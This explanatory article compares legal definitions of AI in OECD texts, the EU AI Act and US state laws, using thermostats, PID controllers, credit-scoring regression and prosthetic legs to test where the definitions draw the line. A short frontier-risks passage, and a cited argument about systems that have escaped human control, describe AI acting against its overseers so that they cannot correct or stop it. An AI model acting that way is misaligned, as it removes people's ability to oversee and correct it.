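# Legal definitions of AI: control software, general-purpose models and frontier risk

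## Legal definitions, feedback controllers and general-purpose models

Most laws on artificial intelligence (AI) set their scope by defining an "AI system", the legal term for the software or machine that the law covers. The wording differs from law to law, but many of the definitions have a common source. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They traced most of the definitions to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that publishes non-binding principles on AI. The OECD definition dates from 2019, and member countries revised it in 2023. In essence, it covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a close variant.

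Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), a handbook that compares legal definitions, groups them into four families. One comes from the OECD, one from a US defence statute, one from a US bill on automated decisions, and one from the AI Act's separate provisions on general-purpose AI.

Critics of the OECD wording argue that it is broad enough to cover a thermostat, yet the laws based on it do little about the most capable AI models. The legal scholar Weitzel (2025) makes the fullest version of this criticism in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, which collects a hundred definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. Weitzel found that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would cover a sundial or a dollar-store calculator. A sundial qualifies if "infer" is read literally, because it converts the angle of the sun into the time. Weitzel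 also argues that common wording about a system's "objectives" could exclude a system that has escaped human control, which is the kind lawmakers most want to regulate.

Others criticize only the breadth of the definitions. *How VADER is your AI?* (2024), a research paper on defining AI for regulation, argues that some definitions fail to separate AI from other software and include work from mathematics, statistics and engineering. Truth on the Market's *Navigating the AI Frontier, Part I* (2024) notes early fears that the AI Act would cover virtually all software, and describes the final definition as still very broad.

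### Scope definitions and duty triggers

A scope definition sets out what a law can apply to. A duty trigger is a further condition, such as a use, a risk class or a size, under which someone owes a duty. Much of the argument about thermostats depends on distinguishing the two.

The AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding on courts, count an e-mail spam filter as an AI system if it has learned from labelled messages. A program that uses much the same technique to rank job applicants is also an AI system. But recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses and spam filtering is not, so only the maker of the recruitment tool has to manage its risks, test it before launch, keep event logs and design it so that people can oversee it.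 The Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

*Defining “AI”*, a set of slides by Kaminski, a law professor, for a Colorado task force, notes that legal definitions of AI are often broad and that "the gatekeeping happens in other parts of the law". A thermostat could therefore fall within the scope of a law without its maker having any duties under it. The same logic is less reassuring for very capable models, because a broad definition puts no duty on their developers unless something else in the law triggers one. The AI Act deals with this by giving general-purpose models their own definition and chapter.

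A legal definition is over-inclusive if it covers things that do not pose the risk the law is aimed at, and under-inclusive if it leaves out things that do. Schuett (2023), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, connects both faults to general legal principles. An over-inclusive rule violates the principle of proportionality because it regulates more than its purpose requires, and an under-inclusive rule is ineffective. Schuett's example of over-inclusion is a game-playing program, which pursues goals, as many definitions of AI require, but plainly does not need regulation. The example of under-inclusion is a definition limited to machines that achieve their goals, which would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians.

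A single definition can be both too narrow and too broad. Weitzel points out that if a law against abusive images covered only the image-generating method common in 2018, it would miss the method that had become standard by 2024. It would presumably also catch harmless uses of the older method.

Whether a definition is over-inclusive or under-inclusive depends on what the law is for. Schuett judges a definition against the aim of the particular regulation, whereas Weitzel calls it over-inclusive if it captures weak systems and under-inclusive if it misses powerful ones. Weitzel's test suits a law about dangerous capabilities but suits a law about unfair lending rather badly, since a crude scoring program can turn people down for credit as effectively as a sophisticated one.

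### How thermostats and PID controllers work

A thermostat does the same job as control software on a small scale. It reads a sensor and adjusts a machine to keep some quantity near a target. If the target is 20 °C, a simple on-off thermostat might switch the heater on when the reading drops below 19.5 °C and off when it rises above 20.5 °C. The gap between the two settings stops the heater from switching on and off every few seconds. The heater warms the room, which changes the next reading, and that reading determines what the heater does next, in a loop that engineers call feedback.

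The drawback of on-off control is that the heater has only full power and none, so the temperature keeps swinging around the target. A PID controller, the standard industrial controller, varies the power instead. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative, after the three terms of its formula:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here u is the output, heater power as a percentage of the maximum. The error e is the target minus the reading. The integral ∫e dt is the error accumulated over time, and de/dt is the error's rate of change. The constants Kp, Ki and Kd, called gains, set the weight of each term.

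Take a room at 18 °C, a target of 20 °C, and gains of Kp = 10, Ki = 0.01 and Kd = 60.

- The error is 2 °C, so the proportional term is 10 × 2 = 20.
- The accumulated error stands at 600 degree-seconds, which is what five minutes at two degrees too cold would add up to. The integral term is 0.01 × 600 = 6.
- The room is already warming, so the error is changing by −0.005 °C per second. The derivative term is 60 × (−0.005) = −0.3.

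Heater power is therefore 20 + 6 − 0.3 = 25.7%.

Suppose the heater needs 15% power just to replace the heat that the room loses. With the proportional term alone, it would supply 15% only while the room was 1.5 °C too cold, so the temperature would settle 1.5 °C below the target. The integral term corrects this, because the accumulated error keeps growing and raising the power as long as the room is too cold. The derivative term reduces the power as the room approaches the target, which helps to prevent overshoot.

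Li, Ang and Chong (2006), in *Patents, software and hardware for PID control*, trace PID control to 1910, decades before the digital computer, and credit it largely to Elmer Sperry's ship autopilot. They report that more than 90% of practical control systems use it, from cameras to chemical plants. That figure is twenty years old, but it suggests how much ordinary machinery a definition of AI would cover if it included PID control.

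### Fixed rules, learned rules and models

A PID controller has a memory of sorts, because it carries the accumulated error forward, but it applies the same formula for as long as it runs. Someone chooses the formula's three gains beforehand, perhaps with a tuning rule that engineers have used since 1942. The controller is therefore a fixed-rule system, meaning that its behaviour follows only from rules written by people, with nothing learned from data.

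A machine-learning system derives some of its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them all. Weitzel illustrates the difference with a robot vacuum cleaner. A programmer could write out the route step by step, such as two feet forward, then turn left. This may work for one room but becomes tedious for a large or complicated layout. The robot could instead start by moving at random, record every collision, and use those records to work out how best to get around. The data may show that turning left after a bump usually works. The programmer still decides what counts as success but does not write the instruction to turn left.

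The spam filter works on the same principle. People label messages as spam or not spam, and the program finds patterns that distinguish the two and applies them to new messages. Some systems keep learning after they are delivered to customers, while others do not.

Whether a system's behaviour is learned or fixed does not determine how dangerous or complex it is. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, played well using what engineers had given it. OECD's *What is AI?*, an article on the revised definition, explains that engineers supplied the rules of the game and that the good moves came largely from an extensive search through possible continuations. The article also warns that a simple system can still carry risk, although checking its safety may be easier.

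Learning produces a model. For the neural networks behind today's leading AI, Sun and colleagues define the model as the trained parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, together with the architecture, which is the structure of calculations that uses those numbers. Earlier models mostly did one job each. That changed around 2021, when researchers began to speak of "foundation models", which learn from massive amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. A large language model, the most familiar example, learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The same model can then translate, summarise, answer questions or write computer code.

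The AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Some statutes identify them by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

A model needs other components before a person can use it. Sun and colleagues describe an AI system as a model plus these components, including an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs. ChatGPT is a system, and in early 2023 its model was GPT-3.5. That year Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train the model, then allowed it back after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the service, but any personal data the model had absorbed may well have stayed in it.

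In China, by contrast, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It found that the components around the underlying model had caused it to produce the material, so the fault lay with the developers rather than the model.

Lawmakers and standards bodies have much more experience defining AI systems than AI models. Sun and colleagues searched academic papers and official documents and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Kaminski's history of the subject helps explain the imbalance. Drafters typically had in mind a machine making decisions about people, and they added provisions on general-purpose models later, often awkwardly. A regulator can look up a recruitment tool's use on a list, but a model that can do thousands of things has no fixed use, so use is a poor basis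 for deciding which duties apply to the company that trained it.

### Frontier risks

The harms at issue with frontier models also differ from those of a biased recruitment tool: they are serious cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and loss of human control. One worry is that a model could find and exploit flaws in important computer systems, either at a criminal's request or while doing some other task. Another is that it could help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen by giving them expertise they would otherwise lack. Loss of human control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it.

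Kaminski notes that rules on general-purpose models address different uses and harms from the rest of AI law, and that the 2023 US executive order on AI was mainly concerned with national security. That order, since revoked, singled out models that perform very well at tasks posing "a serious risk to security", the economy or public health. A general definition of AI systems contains no such test, so lawmakers who want to cover these dangers have to put the test elsewhere.

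Supporters of a broad definition would cover many systems and assign duties according to risk. Opponents want a narrower definition that excludes ordinary software from the law altogether. Schuett and others would set a law's scope by naming risky techniques, uses and capabilities instead of using the term "AI". Other proposals would target frontier models directly, identifying them by their training compute, the capabilities they show in tests, or how far they can act without a human.

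## How the OECD and EU definitions apply to thermostats and PID controllers

Whether a thermostat is an AI system depends on a few words in the OECD definition, and the OECD changed several of them in 2023. The EU then used the revised text, with small changes, for Article 3(1) of the AI Act.

| Part of the definition | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | machine-based system | machine-based system | machine-based system |
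| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | as OECD 2023 |
| What it does | makes outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | as OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations or decisions | the same plus content, as examples | as OECD 2023 |
| Effect | influences "real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | as OECD 2023 |
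| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | as OECD 2019 |
| Adaptiveness | absent | systems also vary in adaptiveness after deployment | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

The OECD made some of the 2023 changes in response to language models. It notes in an explainer on the revision that nobody explicitly programs the objectives of a system like ChatGPT. The system acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback during training, so the OECD removed the words "human-defined". It added "content" to make clear that the definition covers software that generates text, images or video.

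The revision also added the word "infers". Under the 2019 text, a machine only had to be able to make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people had set, and a thermostat that switches on a heater to reach 20 °C does roughly that. "Infers" is the only word that might exclude a thermostat, but the OECD does not seem to have added it for that purpose. Its stated reason was to underline the role of input, including rules and data, in operating an AI system.

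The AI Act includes autonomy and adaptiveness in the definition itself, whereas the OECD's 2023 text covers them in a separate sentence about how systems differ. The Act also keeps the phrase "varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had just dropped because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changes over time.

All three texts draw on the account of agents in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which the OECD's experts used as their starting point. The textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, such as motors and valves. The mechanism connecting the two can be anything from a single rule to a large neural network. A thermostat has a sensor and an actuator, so it counts as an agent under this definition, just as a self-driving car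 does.

The OECD acknowledges that its definition is broad. It says in *What is AI?* that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software, only a continuum of features, and that "additional criteria may be needed" to narrow or adapt the definition for a particular context. This is reasonable for a body that issues non-binding principles, but a legislature that adopts the wording has to supply the extra criteria itself. The EU supplied some in recital 12, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, and the European Commission added more in its guidelines.

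### The seven elements of the EU definition

The European Commission divides Article 3(1) into seven elements. The room controller from the earlier example is a PID program on a small chip, with a target of 20 °C and three gains that an engineer set by hand.

The controller is machine-based. The Commission understands "machine" to include hardware and software and expects an AI system to be "computationally driven". Even a biological system would qualify as machine-based if it provided computing capacity.

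Autonomy is almost as easy to satisfy. Under Recital 12, a system needs "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and the Commission excludes only systems designed to run solely under full manual control. A program that needs someone to type in data still qualifies if it then produces the output by itself. The room controller can run for months without anyone touching it. But most software can also run unattended. Linklaters' *EU – Guidance on “AI systems”*, a law firm's commentary, gives the example of Microsoft Word, which needs no continuing intervention from Microsoft.

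Russell and Norvig's textbook uses "autonomy" more strictly than the Act, whose meaning is closer to plain automation. In the textbook's classical sense, as Poretschkin (2026) explains in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, an agent is autonomous to the extent that it relies on its own perceptions and learning instead of its designer's knowledge. A hand-tuned PID controller would have practically no autonomy in that sense, because the engineer supplied all the knowledge it uses to heat a room.

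Adaptiveness is optional, since an AI system only "may" have it. The recital equates adaptiveness with self-learning, but engineers would dispute that. Rossi, Gennari and colleagues, in *The AI system Definition under the AI Act, a New Nomen Rosae?*, give the example of an artificial leg that adapts without learning, by switching to another stored set of control parameters when its wearer starts to climb stairs. Some PID controllers change their gains in the same way. The room controller does not, but this does not affect whether it counts as an AI system.

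The fourth element is an objective, which can be explicit or implicit. The 20 °C target is explicit. The OECD also accepts objectives that are implicit in rules, so a simple on-off thermostat can meet this element even if it contains only the rule "below 19.5 °C, switch on". The OECD's example is a driving system that contains the rule to stop at a red light but not the rule's purpose, which is to avoid accidents.

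The controller's output, 25.7% of full heater power in the earlier example, is most naturally classed as a decision. The Commission describes decisions as conclusions or choices that automate something people traditionally handled by judgement. Setting a heater's power is a simple case, but people did once have to judge how much coal to put on the fire. The classification matters little because the Act's list of outputs is only a list of examples. The heater warms the room, so the controller also meets the last element of the definition, influence on a physical or virtual environment.

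So the controller meets every requirement except possibly the fifth, inference. Villalobos-Quesada's *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* found the same pattern with rule-based spell checkers, tax calculators and appointment schedulers, which all run on machines, have objectives, produce outputs and influence some environment.

### What it means to infer how to generate outputs

In its explainer, the OECD treats inference as something that happens while a system is running. The system computes an output by passing an input through one or more models. The OECD gives the example of a neural network that recognises objects in pictures. It describes the network as "a parameterised algebraic expression" made up of additions, multiplications and some nonlinear operations.

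Like a neural network, a PID controller on a chip evaluates an algebraic expression, but with three parameters instead of millions or billions. It approximates the integral with a running total and the derivative with the difference between two readings, so it needs little more than addition and multiplication. If its formula counts as a model, the controller infers the heater setting.

The OECD uses "model" broadly, for a core component of a system that turns inputs into outputs, and it allows for models that people develop by hand. A PID controller can fit that description, although control engineers might object that it has no model. They use the word for a description of the thing under control, in this case how quickly the room gains and loses heat, and a PID controller works without one.

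The OECD (2024) clarified in its *Explanatory memorandum on the updated OECD definition of an AI system* that "infer how to generate outputs" should also refer to the building phase, in which developers derive a model from inputs or data. This does not exclude the PID controller, even though nobody derived its formula from a data set. The word "also" means that the phrase still covers what a system does while running, and the OECD counts the knowledge, rules and code that people put into a system during development as input. The three gains an engineer sets arguably qualify as such input.

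EU law puts more weight on how developers built the system. Recital 12 describes inference both as the process of obtaining outputs and as a capability to "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". The Commission associates that capability mainly with the building phase, and it reads "infers how" in Article 3(1) as referring to that phase. The qualifying techniques are machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which a system reasons from facts and rules that experts have encoded.

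On this approach, two controllers could run the same formula with the same gains, but only one might be an AI system, depending on where the gains came from.

*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) emphasises the word "how" in the requirement that an AI system infer how to generate outputs. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, can be extremely complicated, but it works out its output by a method that people wrote, so it does not infer how to produce it. A PID controller also follows a method that people wrote. By contrast, a system that learned from past cases how to decide asylum applications would be AI.

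Hermanns and colleagues have more trouble with logic-based systems. In principle, a program could derive a method for deciding asylum cases by logical inference and then apply it, but they doubt that such a program can exist, and the logicians they informally asked were also unconvinced. They add that, in a broad sense, every program infers from a symbolic representation of its task. Unless one finds a narrower reading, the recital's second family of AI techniques therefore covers either almost no programs or far too many.

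### Human-written rules and the Commission's four exclusions

Under Recital 12, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A PID controller closely fits this description, because an engineer wrote the formula and chose its gains, and the chip carries out the instructions.

The recital has less legal force than its wording suggests. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to later amendments of the Act, explains that recitals do not bind on their own, although authorities and courts use them to interpret a law's articles. Hermanns and colleagues conclude that the exclusion covers traditional rule-based systems, even complex ones used for high-risk purposes, so an asylum system that directly applies human-written rules would fall outside the Act. They report that some legal scholars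 object because a large enough set of rules can be as opaque as a learned model.

The Commission's guidelines describe four groups of software that may be able to infer "in a narrow manner" but still fall outside the definition:

- Systems that improve mathematical optimisation, which means finding the best solution according to some measure. One example is machine learning that speeds up a physical simulation of the atmosphere. Another is a program that allocates power and bandwidth on a communications satellite.
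- Basic data processing, which follows fixed instructions that people programmed. Databases, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards belong here.
- Classical heuristics, meaning rules of thumb that find a good enough answer when an exact one would take too long. The example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions.
- Simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's.

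The Commission does not mention thermostats or PID controllers, but they most obviously fit its category of basic data processing. Rossi and colleagues apply the exclusion for rules to a very similar algorithm, which detects when an artificial foot is touching the ground by checking whether a signal has risen above a threshold that the user set. They conclude that the algorithm falls outside the Act. A digital on-off thermostat makes the same kind of comparison with a temperature.

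To count as basic data processing, a system must involve no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of its life. Engineers often choose PID gains by simulating the plant on a computer, which is modelling. A lawyer could argue that this brings the controller back within the definition of AI, although it was the engineer who did the modelling.

The four exclusions are not fully consistent with the rest of the guidelines. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques, then excludes a chess program whose main activity is search. Deep Blue, the OECD's example of a system that reasons without learning, chose its moves in much the same way, so it apparently counts as AI under the OECD definition but falls under the Commission's exclusion for classical heuristics. The Commission also lists sorting and searching among the operations by which AI systems reason,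 but classifies a database that sorts and filters records as basic data processing, which is excluded. It calls early expert systems for medical diagnosis a "prominent example" of AI, yet later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ.

The exclusion of optimisation is particularly hard to follow because training a neural network is itself an optimisation problem, in which the training program looks for the parameters that minimise the network's errors. Linklaters calls the exclusion odd for this reason, and notes that the exemption for weather models seems to depend on a system's purpose rather than its technology.

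The Commission excludes simple prediction systems because of their "performance", though it accepts that they may technically use machine learning. Rossi and colleagues point out that "performance" could mean a system's accuracy or its behaviour, and that the Commission sets no threshold for either.

### The dispute over logistic regression

The most contested exclusion concerns credit scores, but the answer also affects controllers. Logistic regression estimates the probability of an event, such as a borrower failing to repay. It multiplies each fact about the borrower by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total z, and converts z into a probability p between 0 and 1:

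p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

People choose the form of the equation, and a computer finds the weights that best fit past loans. Lenders often convert the result into a scorecard. Poretschkin reproduces one in which a high monthly income adds 5 points and a record of at least two late payments subtracts 29.

In a disputed sentence, the Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate long-established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Credit scoring is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and a large share of it uses logistic regression. If logistic regression is outside the definition, the Act does not apply to that share.

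*Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU’s definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed the guidelines.

The German Banking Industry Committee reads the sentence as an exemption. Its *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), written on behalf of about 2,500 financial and insurance companies, says that the guidelines explicitly placed linear and logistic regression out of scope. The committee argues that people fully specify the structure of such a model, that anyone can trace how each input affects the result, and that supervisors already examine these models closely. It accepts that regression can be part of an AI system when other components learn which inputs to use or keep changing the weights.

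The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) reads the same sentence the other way in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It argues that the exclusion covers regression only as a tool for optimisation, and that regression used to make decisions about people remains within the Act. The Commission distinguishes software that improves its own computing performance from software that adjusts its "decision making models". The ICCL also objects to the Commission's explanation that these methods can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Under recital 12, the capacity to infer is what takes a system beyond basic data processing. The Commission also argues that people have used the methods for many years, which the ICCL considers irrelevant.

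Villalobos-Quesada also thinks the Commission probably meant software that speeds up the calculation of a regression. This reading fits the grammar better, since the sentence excludes systems that accelerate the methods, not the methods themselves. It is still puzzling, because regression is a statistical model, not an optimisation method. Rossi and colleagues saw no difficulty and took optimisation methods of this kind to be excluded.

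The Act's drafting history slightly supports the ICCL's position. After critics objected to the techniques listed in the Commission's 2021 draft, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, proposed a compromise text that named logistic regression as a machine-learning technique. The final Act contains no such list, so this is only weak evidence of what the Act means.

Poretschkin grades systems by how much of them the data determine, which makes the disagreement more precise. At level 0, people fix everything. At level 1, people choose the form of an equation and the data determine its coefficients, as in ordinary logistic regression. At level 2, the data also determine which options are used from a list people made beforehand, such as which facts about a borrower to include. At level 3, the data shape the structure itself, such as the branches of a decision tree. At level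 4, which includes large language models, the system also learns how to represent its inputs. Levels 3 and 4 fit the recital's phrase about deriving models from data. Level 1 falls inside or outside the definition depending on how one reads the Commission's sentence. The case for including level 2 is stronger than for level 1 but weaker than for levels 3 and 4.

To test the scheme, Poretschkin built two scorecards from the same 150,000 borrower records. In the first, software divided incomes and payment histories into bands and chose which facts to use, which put the scorecard at level 3. In the second, a person made those choices and the computer only fitted the weights, which put it at level 1. Only the first is clearly an AI system, though the two ranked borrowers almost equally well. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, the first would rank the defaulter as the greater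 risk about 85.2% of the time and the second about 85.0%.

Linklaters suggests that doubts about the definition may matter little in practice, because the sophisticated technology in heavily regulated uses will usually count as AI however the definition is read. Credit scoring is a fairly large exception.

### Six controllers under the three texts

Many self-tuning controllers also fit numbers to an equation that people chose, which places them at level 1 alongside logistic regression. One common method starts with the controller switching the heater fully on and off so that the temperature swings around the target. Suppose the power moves 50 percentage points either side of its midpoint and the temperature swings 2 °C either side of the target. A standard formula gives the gain at which proportional control alone would keep the room oscillating:

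4 × 50 / (π × 2) ≈ 31.8

The 1942 tuning rule then sets Kp to 0.6 times this figure, or about 19, and uses the time between swings to set the other two gains. An engineer could do the same by hand with a thermometer, a stopwatch and a calculator.

A model predictive controller, by contrast, contains a model of how the building heats and cools. For example, full power might warm the room by 3 °C an hour, and the room might lose 1 °C an hour with the heater off. Every few minutes, the controller takes a new reading and uses the model to compare heating plans for the next several hours. It picks the cheapest plan that keeps the room comfortable and carries out only the first step before planning again.

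A bimetal thermostat is at the simple end of the range and has no software. Its two bonded strips of different metals expand by different amounts as they warm, so the pair bends and opens a switch. A learning thermostat records when people turn the heating up or down and builds a schedule from their habits. A controller trained by reinforcement learning tries many ways of running a building, usually in a simulation, and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score for comfort and low energy use.

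The table shows whether each of the six is likely to be an AI system. These are interpretations, since no authority has ruled on any of them.

| Controller | What data determine | OECD 2023 text, read with its explainer | Article 3(1) alone | Article 3(1) with recital 12 and guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bimetal thermostat | nothing | doubtful | doubtful | no |
| PID, gains set by hand | nothing | probably yes | doubtful | probably no |
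| Self-tuning PID | the gains | probably yes | probably yes | doubtful |
| Model predictive control, model written by engineers | nothing | yes | probably yes | doubtful |
| Learning thermostat | the heating schedule | yes | yes | probably yes |
| Building controller trained by reinforcement learning | most of the control rule | yes | yes | yes |

It is unclear whether a bimetal thermostat counts as an AI system under the first two texts, because neither defines "machine-based" or "infers". Its metal strip converts temperature into a switch position, so it infers in the same sense as Weitzel's sundial. The Commission's requirement that a system be computationally driven excludes the thermostat.

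Critics who say the OECD definition covers a hand-tuned PID controller are largely right. The OECD's explainer describes inference in terms that fit the controller, and nothing in the definition excludes rules that people wrote. An EU court reading Article 3(1) of the AI Act alone would have the same words but not the explainer, and could reasonably decide either way. Recital 12 then points firmly towards exclusion. The criticism is therefore weak against the AI Act as the Commission interprets it, although the exclusion rests on a recital and the Commission's guidelines, neither of which binds a court by itself.

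A self-tuning controller is harder to classify. People wrote both its control formula and its tuning formula, which suggests that humans alone defined its rules. But its gains, which determine how it behaves, come from measurements. Under the Commission's distinction, changing the gains seems closer to adjusting a decision-making model than to speeding up a calculation. If logistic regression infers, this controller probably does too.

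It is also unclear whether model predictive control counts as AI. It plans ahead using encoded knowledge and an optimisation method, both of which the Commission associates with AI, and it is far closer than a PID controller to what most people would call reasoning. But engineers wrote its model and rules, and oil refineries have used the technique since the 1970s. The Commission treats long-established use as a sign of basic data processing. If the program used a neural network to learn its model of the building from data, there would be little doubt that it counts as AI.

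The learning thermostat should qualify as an AI system, because it derives its schedule from occupants' behaviour instead of following one that someone wrote. A very crude version that only averaged last week's settings might not qualify, because it would closely resemble forecasting tomorrow's temperature, the Commission's example of a system outside the definition. The controller trained by reinforcement learning qualifies, because the Commission names that technique as a form of machine learning. It would remain an AI system even if its makers froze its behaviour before selling it, because the definition does not require learning after deployment.

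### A robotic leg with a PID controller inside

Real machines often combine several kinds of control. Rossi and colleagues, a group of lawyers and bioengineers in Pisa, tried to classify robotic knee and ankle prostheses that their institute had developed. They went through the Act and the guidelines in about ten hours of workshops in March and April 2025.

The prostheses have three layers of control. The bottom layer is a PID controller that adjusts the current to the motor according to the difference between the intended and measured turning force. The middle layer calculates how much force the joint needs from moment to moment, using a model trained beforehand on data from healthy people. The top layer selects the activity, such as walking on level ground or climbing stairs. For now a person makes that selection, but the engineers hope to automate it.

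The group had no doubt that the device was machine-based, had objectives and influenced a physical environment. It was also autonomous to some degree. Its lower layers work without human input once someone has selected the activity, although the leg as a whole generally moves only in response to its wearer. The group had difficulty with the inference criterion and warned that the definition "risks being over-comprehensive" because "most, if not all, control algorithms are based on inferences".

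The paper does not settle whether the prosthesis is an AI system. If it is, it would be high-risk because it is a medical device, and its developers would have to comply with two sets of rules. According to the paper, automated systems in general are quite likely to meet the definition, since the seven elements need not all be present during both development and use.

The middle layer seems to determine whether the prosthesis is an AI system. Developers trained it on data, so it is much more likely than the PID controller below it to count as performing inference. Poretschkin gives a system with several components the level of its highest-graded component. On that approach the prosthesis would be an AI system even though its PID controller alone would not. The German Banking Industry Committee would instead ask whether the learned part materially shapes the system's decisions, which a model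 that calculates the force at every step presumably does. A PID controller can therefore be part of a regulated AI system because of the software that sets its targets.

### Court rulings and revised guidelines

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation of Article 3(1), and it does not appear to have done so as of early December 2026. The Commission's guidelines date from February 2025, and their final text was adopted that July. The Commission said they were designed to "evolve over time", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU expands on ‘AI’ definition under act* (2025), but it does not seem to have revised them since.

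In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidance on which AI systems are high-risk. The guidance deals only with that classification, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, so it does not settle what an AI system is. The EU also amended the Act in 2026, postponing the dates for high-risk systems and adding two prohibitions. Villalobos-Quesada's paper, published in September after the EU had adopted the amendments, still quotes Article 3(1) in its original wording.

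The Commission's interpretation may change. In April 2026 the German Banking Industry Committee said it had seen indications that the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, might extend the definition to common statistical methods. The committee asked the Commission to confirm that stand-alone regression models remain outside the definition. Some developers assume that the Act applies. Villalobos-Quesada has seen this in academic research on a logistic regression tool that estimates a patient's risk of rheumatic disease, and reports that a Dutch non-profit advises organisations to "err on the side of caution".

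## How US states define AI and automated decisions

Colorado, Texas and California have each enacted a version of the OECD's definition of AI, but without an equivalent of recital 12 of the EU's AI Act, which excludes systems that only follow rules people wrote. A hand-tuned PID controller probably falls outside the EU Act because of that recital. Colorado and California also have a different kind of definition, for automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which does not mention inference. The National Conference of State Legislatures' *State Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Related Terms Definition Examples* (2024) reports no consensus on a uniform definition.

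| Text | Operative words | Source of the wording | Exclusion of fixed-rule systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs" | OECD 2023 | none |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025) | the same | OECD 2023 | none |
| California AB 2885 (2024) | "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" | OECD 2023 | none |
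| 15 U.S.C. 9401 (federal, 2021) | "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner" | OECD 2019, with additions | none stated, but partly implied |
| California ADMT rules (2025) | "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" | not OECD | none |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | "uses computation to generate output" | not OECD | none |

None of the three state definitions of AI explains what "infer" means or how to treat human-written rules. Whether a boiler's PID controller counts as AI is therefore as unclear under them as under Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act read alone. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which deal with frontier developers, add a training-compute test to a general definition.

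Some state bills borrow the federal definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401, which comes from a law on coordinating AI research. It starts with the OECD's 2019 definition, then requires a system to perceive an environment, turn its perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use those models to formulate options. An engineer picks the boiler controller's three gains by hand, without producing a model by automated analysis, so the controller probably falls outside the federal definition, though a self-tuning one might meet it.

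In House Bill 24-1468, the Colorado General Assembly (2024) appears to have replaced an older definition, which required systems to learn from past behaviour and adapt, with the OECD wording. The learning requirement would have excluded nearly every PID controller.

Texas can use a broad definition of AI because its duties mostly depend on intent. Its act, in force since January 2026, forbids, for example, developing or deploying an AI system to encourage self-harm or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Government agencies must also tell consumers when they are interacting with an AI system. These provisions don't require a boiler maker to do anything, even if the boiler's controller counts as AI.

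### Colorado's 2024 law and its list of exclusions

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) used the OECD-style definition but applied most duties only to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in making it. Consequential decisions were those about education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

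Developers and deployers (the businesses using the systems) had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact at least once a year, and let people appeal against adverse decisions.

The law listed 18 kinds of technology as not high-risk, including calculators, databases, firewalls, spell-checkers and AI-enabled video games. But an item lost its exemption if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, which was already the test for being high-risk. The list therefore exempted nothing that the definition didn't already exclude, though it may have reassured software companies.

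Chamber of Progress' *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025), a letter from a technology industry association, argues that defining AI rigorously "without regulating all of consumer software" is difficult if not impossible, and treats the list as an admission of this. The letter describes the items as exceptions to the definition of AI, but they were exceptions to the high-risk category and did not narrow the definition.

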